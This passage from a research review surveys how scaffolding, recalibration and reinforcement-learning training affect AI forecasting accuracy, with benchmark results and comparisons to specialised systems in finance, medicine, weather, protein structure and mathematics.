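The best current models would probably gain less. Murphy found small gains for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, but no statistically clear overall gain for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026, bots that made their forecasts more extreme tended to score lower than those that didn't (correlation −0.30, p = 0.055). If newer models hedge less, a fixed push away from 50% will eventually make them overconfident.

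Checking forecasts against outcomes and refitting the correction avoids this problem, and the method also works for human forecasts. In Alur and colleagues' data, superforecasters' median forecasts would have scored best with an exponent of 1.72, almost the same as the value used for the AIA Forecaster.

### Murphy's written belief state

A model that makes many searches accumulates long search results and may lose track of what matters in them. To prevent this, Murphy's scaffold has the model write a short structured note at each step, with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The model then chooses its next search, and after at most ten steps it submits a forecast. The software averages the forecasts from five such runs.

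In one of Murphy's examples, the model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, its forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% when it read that attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% when the model learned of President Trump's executive order and saw that Google Maps had changed its label. Several searches then produced nothing useful. Before submitting, the model connected two facts it had already found: the site used fixed map images, and staff would have to edit them by hand. It lowered its forecast to 28%. In the other four runs, the model did not make this connection, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%. The site did not change the name in time.

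The method resembles Bayesian updating, in which a forecaster starts with a prior probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Here, though, the model writes down each new probability without using a formula to calculate it.

Murphy tested the scaffold on 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scaffold scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.8 for the forecasts that Cassi's system had submitted at the time. This comparison does not isolate the scaffold's effect, because the two systems used different models and Murphy's ran afterwards, as a backtest. Running the same model with and without the note is a better test.

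| Model | Without the note | With the note | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 73.2 | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 72.3 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) |

The note helped both Gemini models but not GPT-5.4. Murphy does not know why. GPT-5.4 may already track evidence in its own reasoning. But Gemini 3.1 Pro with the note scored higher than GPT-5.4 with or without it, so it is not clear that GPT-5.4 already gets the note's full benefit on its own.

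The gain came mostly from market questions, where the models could see the market price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the note and 84.2 with it. Submitting the market price unchanged would have scored 81.5, so about half of the improvement only brought the model up to the market's score.

The note also made Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs agree more closely. On market questions, the standard deviation between runs fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. Since the benefit of averaging equals the variance between runs, a developer who adds such a note gains much less from paying for extra runs.

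Murphy also tried to replace the model's judgment with explicit Bayesian arithmetic. The model rated each search result twice from 0 to 10, for how typical it would be if the event were going to happen and how typical if it were not. Bayes' rule turned the ratio of the two ratings into a new probability. On 80 questions, the best Bayesian variant scored 65.7, worse than the ordinary scaffold's 70.4 on the same evidence. Wilson also noticed in the prompt experiments that prompts labelled "Bayesian" tended to do worse than the standard one. Both results fit Sutton's argument that hand-built procedures hold back models that can learn to do better.

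### What successful bot makers do

Metaculus surveys bot makers after each season about features that nobody has tested in an experiment, but the surveys can show only correlations. Only prize winners have to answer, so the respondents are unusually successful, and developers who use one good technique may also use several others.

| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
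| Model calls per question | 28 for winners, 7 for others | +0.20 |
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 (among winners) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (among winners) | +0.02 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners did so | −0.19 |

The fall figures, reported by Metaculus, suggested fairly clearly which practices helped. Winners used an average of 1.75 research sources and the others 1.0. Among the winners, capping, which keeps forecasts within limits such as 3% and 97%, had the strongest link with score. This is plausible because logarithmic scores heavily penalize confident mistakes. Of the top 15 winners, 40% calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half.

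Most of the earlier pattern did not recur in the spring survey six months later. Metaculus found no link between scores and either capping or base rates, and no feature was significant after correction. Apart from the use of GPT-5.4, the features most strongly linked to scores were checking similar questions or markets (0.34) and reading web pages directly (0.33).

Newer models might now consider base rates and avoid reckless forecasts without help, but the surveys are too weak to establish this. The fall sample was small, and some of its correlations covered only the winners. With so many features and so few bots, a few strong correlations would appear by chance and disappear the next season. Bots that used more sources and more calls tended to score higher in both seasons, but successful developers may have had more money to spend.

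### Design, spending and what lasts

The AIA Forecaster's lead over plain o3 on ForecastBench, 0.0145 Brier points, comes from both better design and more compute. A fairer baseline is o3 with one round of searches and the same averaging, which scored 0.1174. The full system was 0.0098 better than that. Recalibration alone accounts for about two-thirds of this difference and agentic search for the rest, so the supervisor accounts for none of it. The gain from agentic search also comes partly from compute, since it uses more model calls. Recalibration takes almost no compute, but choosing its settings well requires a record of past forecasts.

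The choice of model can matter more than all of these techniques. Alur and colleagues ran six models through the same scaffold, without the supervisor, on the prediction-market questions. Scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.1195 for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have seen some of the events in training, to 0.1485 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 0.1412, much worse than the older o3's 0.1242, so putting a newer model into an old scaffold won't necessarily improve the result.

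The parts that tell a model how to think look most like temporary fixes. Optimised prompts helped only weak models, the written note helped Gemini but not GPT-5.4, and a fixed correction for hedging is useful only while models hedge. The supervisor may not help even now. Agentic search works, but developers of general-purpose models have their own reasons to build it in.

Access to fresh information, averaging several runs, and recalibration fitted to past results should remain useful with any model. Averaging will help less as runs become more consistent, and recalibration will help less as models become better calibrated. But none of the three gives a specialist much of an advantage for long, because anyone with a plain model can buy search and extra runs, and the recalibration formula is public.

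A specialist may keep more of an advantage in testing. With each new model, developers have to find out again which prompt, search method and correction help. Most of the gains in these experiments are below 0.01 Brier points, and detecting gains that small takes hundreds of resolved questions that are free of leaks and were not used to tune the system. A developer who already has such questions can adapt a scaffold to a new model sooner than one who has to collect them first.

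## Experiments on training models to forecast

Training on outcomes needs the same raw material that developers use to test scaffolds: resolved questions, with evidence from before anyone knew the answers.

### From a resolved question to an update

The startup Lightning Rod Labs trains models to forecast. The procedure in Lightning Rod Labs' *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* is typical of the field:

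1. Software takes a dated news article and writes a question about what will happen next. An article from January 2025 might lead to the question of whether Capital One will get regulatory approval to buy Discover Financial by 31 March.
2. A separate model looks up the answer in later sources.
3. The model in training gets the question and evidence from before the article's date, and forecasts several times. Studies use between 4 and 32 forecasts per question.
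4. A proper scoring rule turns each forecast into a reward. Most studies use one minus the Brier score.
5. The training software compares each reward with the group's average. It makes the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely in future and the reasoning behind below-average forecasts less likely.

Suppose the model forecasts the Capital One question four times and the answer is No. The average reward is 0.665.

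| Forecast | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.91 | +0.245 |
| 50% | 0.75 | +0.085 |
| 60% | 0.64 | −0.025 |
| 80% | 0.36 | −0.305 |

If approval does not happen, the training update strengthens the reasoning that led to a 30% forecast and weakens the reasoning that led to an 80% forecast. This is a mistake if approval really had an 80% chance. Such errors tend to cancel out over many questions, so most studies train on 1,000 to 10,000 questions. The events must also have happened after the model's original training data ends, because otherwise the model could earn rewards by remembering the answers.

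### Why dividing by the spread distorts probabilities

Most of these studies update the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that became known for its success on mathematics problems. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same question from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In forecasting, this division can make a model overconfident.

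Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts range from 75% to 85%. If the event happens, the 85% forecast gets 0.04 more reward than the 75% forecast. If it doesn't happen, the 85% forecast gets 0.16 less. About four in five such events will happen, so the upward pushes (4 × 0.04) and the downward push (1 × 0.16) cancel out and the forecasts stay near 80%. Dividing by the spread of the rewards makes all five pushes equally strong, so the four upward pushes outweigh the downward one and the forecasts rise.

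Ye and colleagues derived the general rule for AlphaBet, their method for training a model to search and forecast. With the division, the model no longer aims for the true probability q of each outcome k, but for a probability proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

where σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards if outcome k happens and ε is a small constant. In the example, σ is four times as large for No as for Yes, so the target is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or 94%. When the forecasts reach 94%, the target moves higher again.

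Ye and colleagues also trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. With the division, its Brier and logarithmic scores got steadily worse during training because its forecasts became too extreme. The outcome it rated most likely was correct on about the same share of questions throughout, so a developer who tracked only that share would have missed the problem.

### Small models against larger ones

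Training for forecasting began with imitation. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) had a model write several explanations and forecasts for each question, kept those with the best Brier scores, and trained a model to imitate them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-as-Label* that this method uses outcomes only to select examples before training. Reinforcement learning instead rewards new forecasts that the model makes throughout training.

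Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had an early success with reinforcement learning in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters (14B), a rough measure of its size, on prediction-market questions and related headlines. It matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1.

In *Future-as-Label*, researchers at Lightning Rod Labs trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated by software from news articles. They tested it on 293 human-written Metaculus questions from after the training period (February 2025 onwards).

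| Model | Brier score on Metaculus questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one forecast | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-235B, one forecast | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-32B after training, one forecast | 0.179 |

Training helped much more than combining seven forecasts or switching to a model seven times the size. But the untrained model was barely better than always answering 50%, so it had a lot of room to improve. Its stated probabilities were off by an average of 22 percentage points, which training reduced to 10. A simple recalibration formula might have achieved part of this reduction, but the researchers did not test one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for comparing training with recalibration using the same data, model and computing budget.

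Lightning Rod's commercial models, called Foresight, use the same approach. The company says Foresight V3 ranked first on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark run by University of Chicago researchers, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Prophet Arena gives every model the same information, so the ranking does not depend on search. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) also reported that V3 was fourth on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard in July 2026, with a Brier Index of 67.7, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters.

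Someone has to think of a possible event before writing a yes-or-no question about it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model called OpenForecaster on open-ended questions they generated from daily news. This 8B model forecast about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, according to the paper's conference version.

Training also made its forecasts for 2025 to 2028 more consistent with one another overall. The researchers' post *OpenForecaster* reports that contradictions fell by 15% overall on one measure, although contradictions between forecasts for an event and its opposite rose by 46%. Consistency is one of the few things anyone can check about a long-range forecast before the outcome is known, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

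### Mantic's trained model

The systems in these studies are simpler than the best tournament bots. Mantic, whose bots have placed near the top of several Metaculus tournaments, tested whether training could improve a system that already had a good scaffold. It published the results in March 2026 in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. Mantic's tournament results up to fall 2025 came from general models without forecasting training, so they are not evidence of whether such training helps.

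Mantic's system first researches a question and summarises the findings. A model then describes several scenarios for when the event might next happen, and software turns these into a probability that it happens before the deadline. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b for this second stage on about 10,000 questions and tested it on questions from Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025. On Mantic's scoring scale, always answering 50% scores 0, perfect foresight scores 100, and always predicting the previous season's frequency of Yes answers scores 22.3.

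Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the test. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added about 3 points rather than 7. The tools and training therefore seem to reinforce each other here, perhaps because a model learns more from an outcome when it has seen the evidence that pointed to that outcome.

The narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro is less convincing than the gain. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions came from spring 2025. The questions did not overlap, but training on what happened in late 2025 could still have taught the model something about events that spring. The general models did not have this advantage, because Mantic chose ones whose training data ended before the tournament.

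### Rewarding agreement with the market

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) rewarded models for agreeing with the current price on the prediction market Polymarket, because single outcomes are a noisy signal. A developer can do this without waiting for the event.

Levy trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the 512 busiest markets, with a short news summary for each, and used the last 128 for testing. On a measure of agreement where higher is better, the models started between −1.7 and −1.0 and ended between −0.4 and −0.3, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger Qwen models did not end up better than the smallest, which suggests that the short summaries limited all of them. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved significantly more than the trained models did. A small model's advantage may therefore depend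 on all the models having little information.

A model that learned this task perfectly would reproduce the market price, which users can already look up. It would be useful only on questions without a market, and Levy did not test it on those. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the choice between rewarding a model on outcomes and rewarding it on prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias, because outcomes are noisy and prices include the market's mistakes.

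In another experiment, Levy trained models on outcomes, and they came to answer 50% to every question. Levy attributed this to noise in the thesis, but later researchers successfully trained models on the outcomes of as few as a thousand events. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted using the standard form of GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards, in the outcome experiments. Levy also acknowledged in the note that the training and test questions were not separated by date, and that eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. These leaks are too few to explain the lead over Claude.

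### When beating frontier models means little

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to do its own searches on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and three other general models. All five models did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25, while the market scored 0.189.

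One reason may be the filter that removed any page that might hint at the outcome. In a run that the paper reproduces, the model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter blocked the pages the model tried to open, so it resorted to searching for Trump's statements from the 2024 election campaign. It answered 20%, and the meeting did not happen, so the run earned a good score without showing much skill at research.

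The ranking also depends on hiding the market price from the models. Showing the price improved the general models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, but the trained Qwen model's by only about 0.04. With the same improvements in the main results, Opus 4.5 would score about 0.20 or better and the Qwen model 0.21.

A September 2026 experiment on share prices gives better evidence of a lead over frontier models, but it has its own complications. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues gave models tools to look up past prices, indicators and news, and asked how much a share would rise or fall over periods from one day to six months. A forecast in the wrong direction scored zero, and one in the right direction scored up to 100 points, depending on how closely its size matched the actual change. If a share rose by 5%, a forecast of +3% scored about 75 points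 and one of +0.5% about 18.

The researchers first trained models to imitate good investigations, then used reinforcement learning on real returns from 2011 to 2023. Their 30B model improved from 27.4 to 54.7 on 396 tasks from 2025 and 2026, while the best general model, GLM-5.3, scored 52.4. Almost four-fifths of the improvement came from predicting the size of moves better. GLM-5.3 got the direction right more often than the trained model (82% of tasks versus 78%), but the moves it predicted were typically less than half as large as the real ones. Small predictions are reasonable when returns are mostly noise, but they earn few points under this scoring rule.

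Nobody gets the direction of share prices right 80% of the time in practice. The models managed it because the researchers had used the real outcomes to select tasks on which the earlier evidence pointed the right way. They also tested the models on all 412 candidate tasks from March to June 2026:

| Forecaster | Selected tasks | All candidate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 54.2 | 35.2 |
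| Rule that extends recent price trends | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Trained 8B model | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 |

The 30B model kept its lead, but the 8B model fell below the simple rule. The general models had done much better on tasks from 2025, probably because their training data covered some of those months. The overall comparison with GLM-5.3 may therefore understate the 30B model's lead.

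This is also the only one of these studies to compare training with a simple correction. Multiplying all of the untrained 8B model's forecasts by the best constant raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6, and using a separate constant for each time horizon raised it to 34.2. Full training raised it to 47.0. The two corrections take almost no computation, and they achieved about a third and nearly half of the gain from full training, respectively.

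### AlphaBet

Many earlier studies collected the evidence before training, so the model learned only how to turn a given set of articles into a probability. AlphaBet also trains the model to search for evidence. On each forecast date, GLM-4.5-Air writes queries, reads articles published by then and can run calculations before it gives a probability for every possible outcome.

AlphaBet also reuses each event by having the model forecast it on several dates before it resolves, with a separate reward for each forecast. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 Polymarket events from August 2025 to February 2026 into 3,965 training tasks this way. The extra tasks add no new outcomes, but they train the model to forecast the same outcome at different lead times.

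The main test uses 230 events from March to May 2026. They come from the collection in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which contains resolved events and 18.8 million dated news articles for training and testing such systems. Most of the events have more than two possible outcomes. The Brier score here sums the squared errors for all outcomes, so its values are higher than on yes-or-no questions. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. The table also includes FutureX, another forecasting benchmark.

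| System | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| with Murphy's scaffold | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| with OpenForecaster's training | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| with AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| with AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 0.497 |

On Forecast-Dojo, AlphaBet raised GLM-4.5-Air to the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model released about seven months later. Without any training, Murphy's scaffold, which includes written notes on the evidence, gave GLM-4.5-Air 57% of AlphaBet's gain on Forecast-Dojo but only 24% on FutureX.

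OpenForecaster's training made the model worse on Forecast-Dojo. Ye and colleagues think this is because the training supplies articles instead of having the model search for them. After training, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4, so it had less information to work from. A training method that works with a fixed set of articles evidently can hurt performance when the model has to find its own.

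Training on several forecast dates per event, rather than one, helped most when the outcome was far off. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 within the last three days. Learning more from each outcome is especially useful for long-range questions because feedback on them is scarcest. In this test, though, "long-range" means weeks or a few months, not years.

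### What a newer model can still use

Training can improve a model's forecasts by helping it find better evidence or estimate better probabilities from that evidence. The difference affects whether the gain lasts once a newer model is available, because the newer model can read the same articles without gaining the older model's skill at interpreting them. To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without doing any searches.

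| Model reading the articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.016 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.011 |

The better articles helped every model. The two newer models, which had no part in AlphaBet's training, gained about 70% as much as the untrained GLM-4.5-Air. The trained model had therefore learned to find articles that are useful in general, and this part of its skill still helped when a stronger model read the articles.

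But finding better articles accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement from 0.702 to 0.628. The rest came from reading the articles better, which newer general models can do without forecasting training. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.623 with the articles the untrained model found, slightly better than the trained model did with its own articles. For someone using Terra, AlphaBet added only the 0.011 improvement from better articles, or about 15% of the original gain.

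Even this may be too generous, because someone using a GPT-5.6 model would normally let it search for itself. In the Forecast-Dojo experiments, Ye and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol, another version of the model, run its own searches, and it scored 0.554 on the same 230 events. The two papers' scores are not fully comparable, since three models that ran under similar conditions in both scored between 0.014 and 0.065 better in the Forecast-Dojo paper. Adding the largest of these differences to Sol's score gives 0.619, still better than AlphaBet's 0.626. No model in either paper matched the market's 0.498.

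GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, so a year of general progress was enough to overtake the trained model. This comparison is not a clean measure of how quickly the advantage from training fades, because the two models come from different developers and GLM-4.5-Air was not a frontier model at release. GLM-5, a later model from the same developer as GLM-4.5-Air, scored 0.625 in the Forecast-Dojo paper. With the same adjustment, it would score between 0.639 and 0.690, so it probably had not caught up with AlphaBet.

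### The missing experiment

The swap replaced the trained model with a newer one without the same training, so it doesn't show how much that training would improve the newer model. GPT-5.6 might gain as much as GLM-4.5-Air did, or it might gain hardly anything because it already reads evidence well. None of these studies applied the same training to a frontier model and its successors and measured how the gain changed.

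The nearest substitute is Thinking Machines' developer guide, *Forecasting with RL*, which applies one training method to two recent open-weight models. Both models were trained on the same 1,024 prediction-market questions, without search, and forecast 256 later ones.

| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.200 | 0.171 | 0.030 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.205 | 0.153 | 0.052 |

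GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models, gained more from training than the smaller model, but the comparison is too weak to show whether training becomes more valuable as models improve. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026 and the test questions start in October 2025, so it may have seen some of the answers in its original training data. The forecasting training could then have taught it to make better use of what it remembered. The scores also varied between checks, with GLM-5.3's Brier score going from 0.178 to 0.194 and then to 0.159.

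Outsiders can train closed models only in the ways the developer allows. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to train OpenAI's o4-mini to forecast through a paid service that OpenAI offered customers. The training cost $1,670 and took about 35 hours of engineering. On 35 live Metaculus questions, the trained bot averaged 3.2 points, while Metaculus's plain o4-mini bot averaged 4.2. The trained bot also had a different scaffold and there were few questions, so the result is no reason to think that such training fails, though it does show that training doesn't guarantee a gain.

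Lightning Rod Labs' own tests give a rough idea of how much of its lead a trained model loses if it stays fixed while general models improve. *Foresight V4* compares several models on Polymarket questions that resolved in early 2026, all with the same information. Foresight V3 scored 0.171 (lower is better), beating GPT-5 by 0.013 but the newer GPT-5.4 by only 0.007, so its lead shrank by almost half. The retrained V4 scored 0.163, which restored the lead over GPT-5.4 to 0.015.

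This pattern is what we would expect if a specialist has to retrain to stay ahead and retraining works. But the company chose the questions and published no margins of error. Progress was also less regular at other developers: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored worse than GPT-5, though both are newer.

### The case that trained models only catch up

Most of the large gains came from models that forecast poorly before training. Qwen3-32B was hardly better than a coin flip, and the untrained stock model scored 27.4, compared with 42.0 for a rule that extends recent trends. Forecast-Dojo also trained a 30B Qwen model to imitate the searches and reasoning of a 235B one. Its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, the largest gain in any of these studies. But the model's original forecasts were worse than assigning equal probabilities to every outcome, and after training it was still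 well behind all 12 general models that the paper tested with the same tools.

A weak model can gain a lot from learning not to exaggerate, to finish its searches and to answer in the right format. In the experiment by Afifi and colleagues, for example, the untrained model submitted a forecast on only 79% of questions, and training raised this to nearly 100%. Frontier models already do these things, so gains on weak models may not carry over to them.

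The methods are also easy to copy. Lightning Rod generated all of V3's training data from public news in a few hours. Turtel et al. and Ye et al. both released their data and trained models. Levy trained small models in two to three hours on a single GPU. A general AI lab that wanted better forecasts could do the same with a much stronger model.

The stock study is the main counterexample. Its 30B model started from an April 2025 Qwen3 model and beat general models released in summer 2026, even on tasks that nobody had selected. General models have probably had little training in predicting the size of share-price moves, so specialised training may keep its advantage longer on narrow tasks like this one than on the broad mix of questions in a Metaculus tournament.

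### Cost, privacy and independent errors

A small model that is only as accurate as a frontier model can still be useful if it is cheaper. Afifi and colleagues estimate that each forecast cost about 1 cent with their trained model and 24 cents with Opus 4.5. Lightning Rod Labs puts the cheaper mode of Foresight V4 at $3.30 per 1,000 forecasts, about a sixth of GPT-5's cost. The savings hardly matter for a single policy question, but they do for someone updating thousands of forecasts every day. They last until a general model offers the same accuracy at a similar price.

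Privacy may be a longer-lasting advantage. Lightning Rod Labs says that Foresight V3 runs on a single graphics chip and that customers can install it on their own systems. A bank or ministry could use it with documents it would never send to an outside AI company, and train it on its own records. Progress in closed models does not help such users, but better open-weight models would.

A trained model can also improve a combined forecast without being its most accurate member, because averaging helps more when the forecasts differ. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, while its trained gpt-oss-120b differed from both. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mantic seems to have chosen this combination using the same questions on which it measured the benefit, which would exaggerate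 the result somewhat. Grok 4 was even harder to replace than the trained model. As far as Mantic knew, Grok 4 had no special training in forecasting, so a user can also get independent errors by adding a general model from another developer.

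## What happened to specialised AI systems in other fields

None of the forecasting experiments followed one method through several generations of frontier models. In some other fields, specialised systems have existed long enough to show what happened when better general models arrived. These histories are weak evidence because there are only a handful, each differs from forecasting in several ways, and people remember them because the outcome was striking.

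### BloombergGPT and Medprompt

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the model's training text was financial and the rest general. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training at $2.67 million. On a test of judging whether news and social media posts were positive or negative about a company, BloombergGPT scored 75 out of 100, while BLOOM, a general model with three and a half times as many parameters, scored 53.

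OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's July 2023 version against BloombergGPT's published scores. The comparison also included small models that other researchers had trained for a single task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
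| Positive or negative tone | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step questions about company reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

BloombergGPT kept a small lead over GPT-4 on finding names. GPT-4 did better on the other three tasks and was already public when BloombergGPT appeared, so anyone choosing a model for those tasks in mid-2023 would have done better with GPT-4. The financial text may still have been useful, because a model as strong as GPT-4 might also have gained from training on it.

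*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2023) introduced Medprompt, a scaffold that helps GPT-4 answer medical exam questions. For each new question, Medprompt finds similar questions with known answers and adds them to the prompt, along with explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier. It then asks GPT-4 the question several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes a majority vote. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from 81.4% to 90.2%. GPT-4 had no specialist medical training, but with Medprompt it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist system.

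Ten months later, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain prompt, and it cost less to run than GPT-4 with Medprompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of Medprompt still helped. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason step by step, which Medprompt's worked examples were meant to encourage. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered the model's MedQA score, but running it several times and taking a vote still improved results on every benchmark. In the experiments on forecasting scaffolds, the benefit of averaging also lasted better than the benefit of instructions on how to think.

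Medprompt also remained useful as a cheaper option. With it, GPT-4o answered about 92% of MedQA questions correctly for around $50, while o1-preview answered 96% correctly for around $500 when five of its answers were combined by vote.

It would have been hard to predict from the trend how long Medprompt's lead would last. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's models had improved from 78.9% in March 2023 to 84.4% in August 2024, or about 0.3 points a month. At that rate, closing Medprompt's 8.8-point lead would have taken 27 months, but one release with a new kind of training ended it after ten months. The FutureEval trend of 0.9 points a month already includes the switch to reasoning models, but another change of that size could shorten a forecasting scaffold's lead in the same way.

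### Weather and protein structure

General models have not caught up with specialised ones in every field. Learned weather models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather use atmospheric measurements to predict temperature, wind and pressure at points on a grid. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* concluded in August 2026 that no agent based on a language model matches them in numerical prediction. Language models instead work with the output of weather models. In *AFDBench* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026), a small language model learned to use figures from Google's WeatherNext 2 to write the kind of discussion that US weather offices publish with their forecasts.

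Although these weather models are specialised, they fit Sutton's Bitter Lesson because they rely on data and computation rather than hand-written rules. They also don't show that outsiders can keep a lead over the laboratories that build general models, since Google develops both WeatherNext and Gemini.

The gap is even larger in predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four frontier chat models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without using tools. They scored the results by similarity to the real structure, where 1 is a perfect match. The chat models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22, hardly better than a random chain at about 0.14. The best dedicated system averaged between 0.87 and 0.96 on the three larger test sets from which these proteins came.

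Part of the gap may come from the form of the answer. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) asked general models which parts of a protein touch each other despite being far apart along its chain. They used 12 proteins whose structures were published recently and had no close relatives among older structures. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about 37% of the pairs it named and Gemini 4 Neon about 28%, compared with 8% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 2% by chance. General models are therefore learning something about protein structure, but they are still far from being able to write out a structure. Mungall and Joachimiak did not test dedicated systems on the same proteins.

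A general model doesn't need to learn to predict protein structures, because it can run a folding program as a tool. Better general models may therefore increase the use of specialised ones. A forecasting system is less likely to become such a tool, because much of its work is searching and reasoning, which general models also do.

### A test on unpublished mathematics

Research mathematics resembles event forecasting more than weather or protein prediction does, because its problems and answers are mostly text and outside developers build scaffolds around the same general models. The First Proof project tests such systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. In the third batch, in October 2026, each system had 24 hours to answer ten problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written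 them.

First Proof (2026) announced the main results. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for all five systems, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system used.

| System | General models used | Correct out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, three Claude and Gemini models | 9 | $1,888 |
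| GPT-6 Astra with a prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

The top three systems were GPT-6 Astra alone and two scaffolds built on it. One scaffold did better than the model alone and the other did worse. Most outside bots in Metaculus's tournaments also score below the best plain bot. Siege and Humanize ran on other models, so their scores are weak evidence about their scaffolds. Siege also left five problems unanswered, which avoided the penalty for wrong answers.

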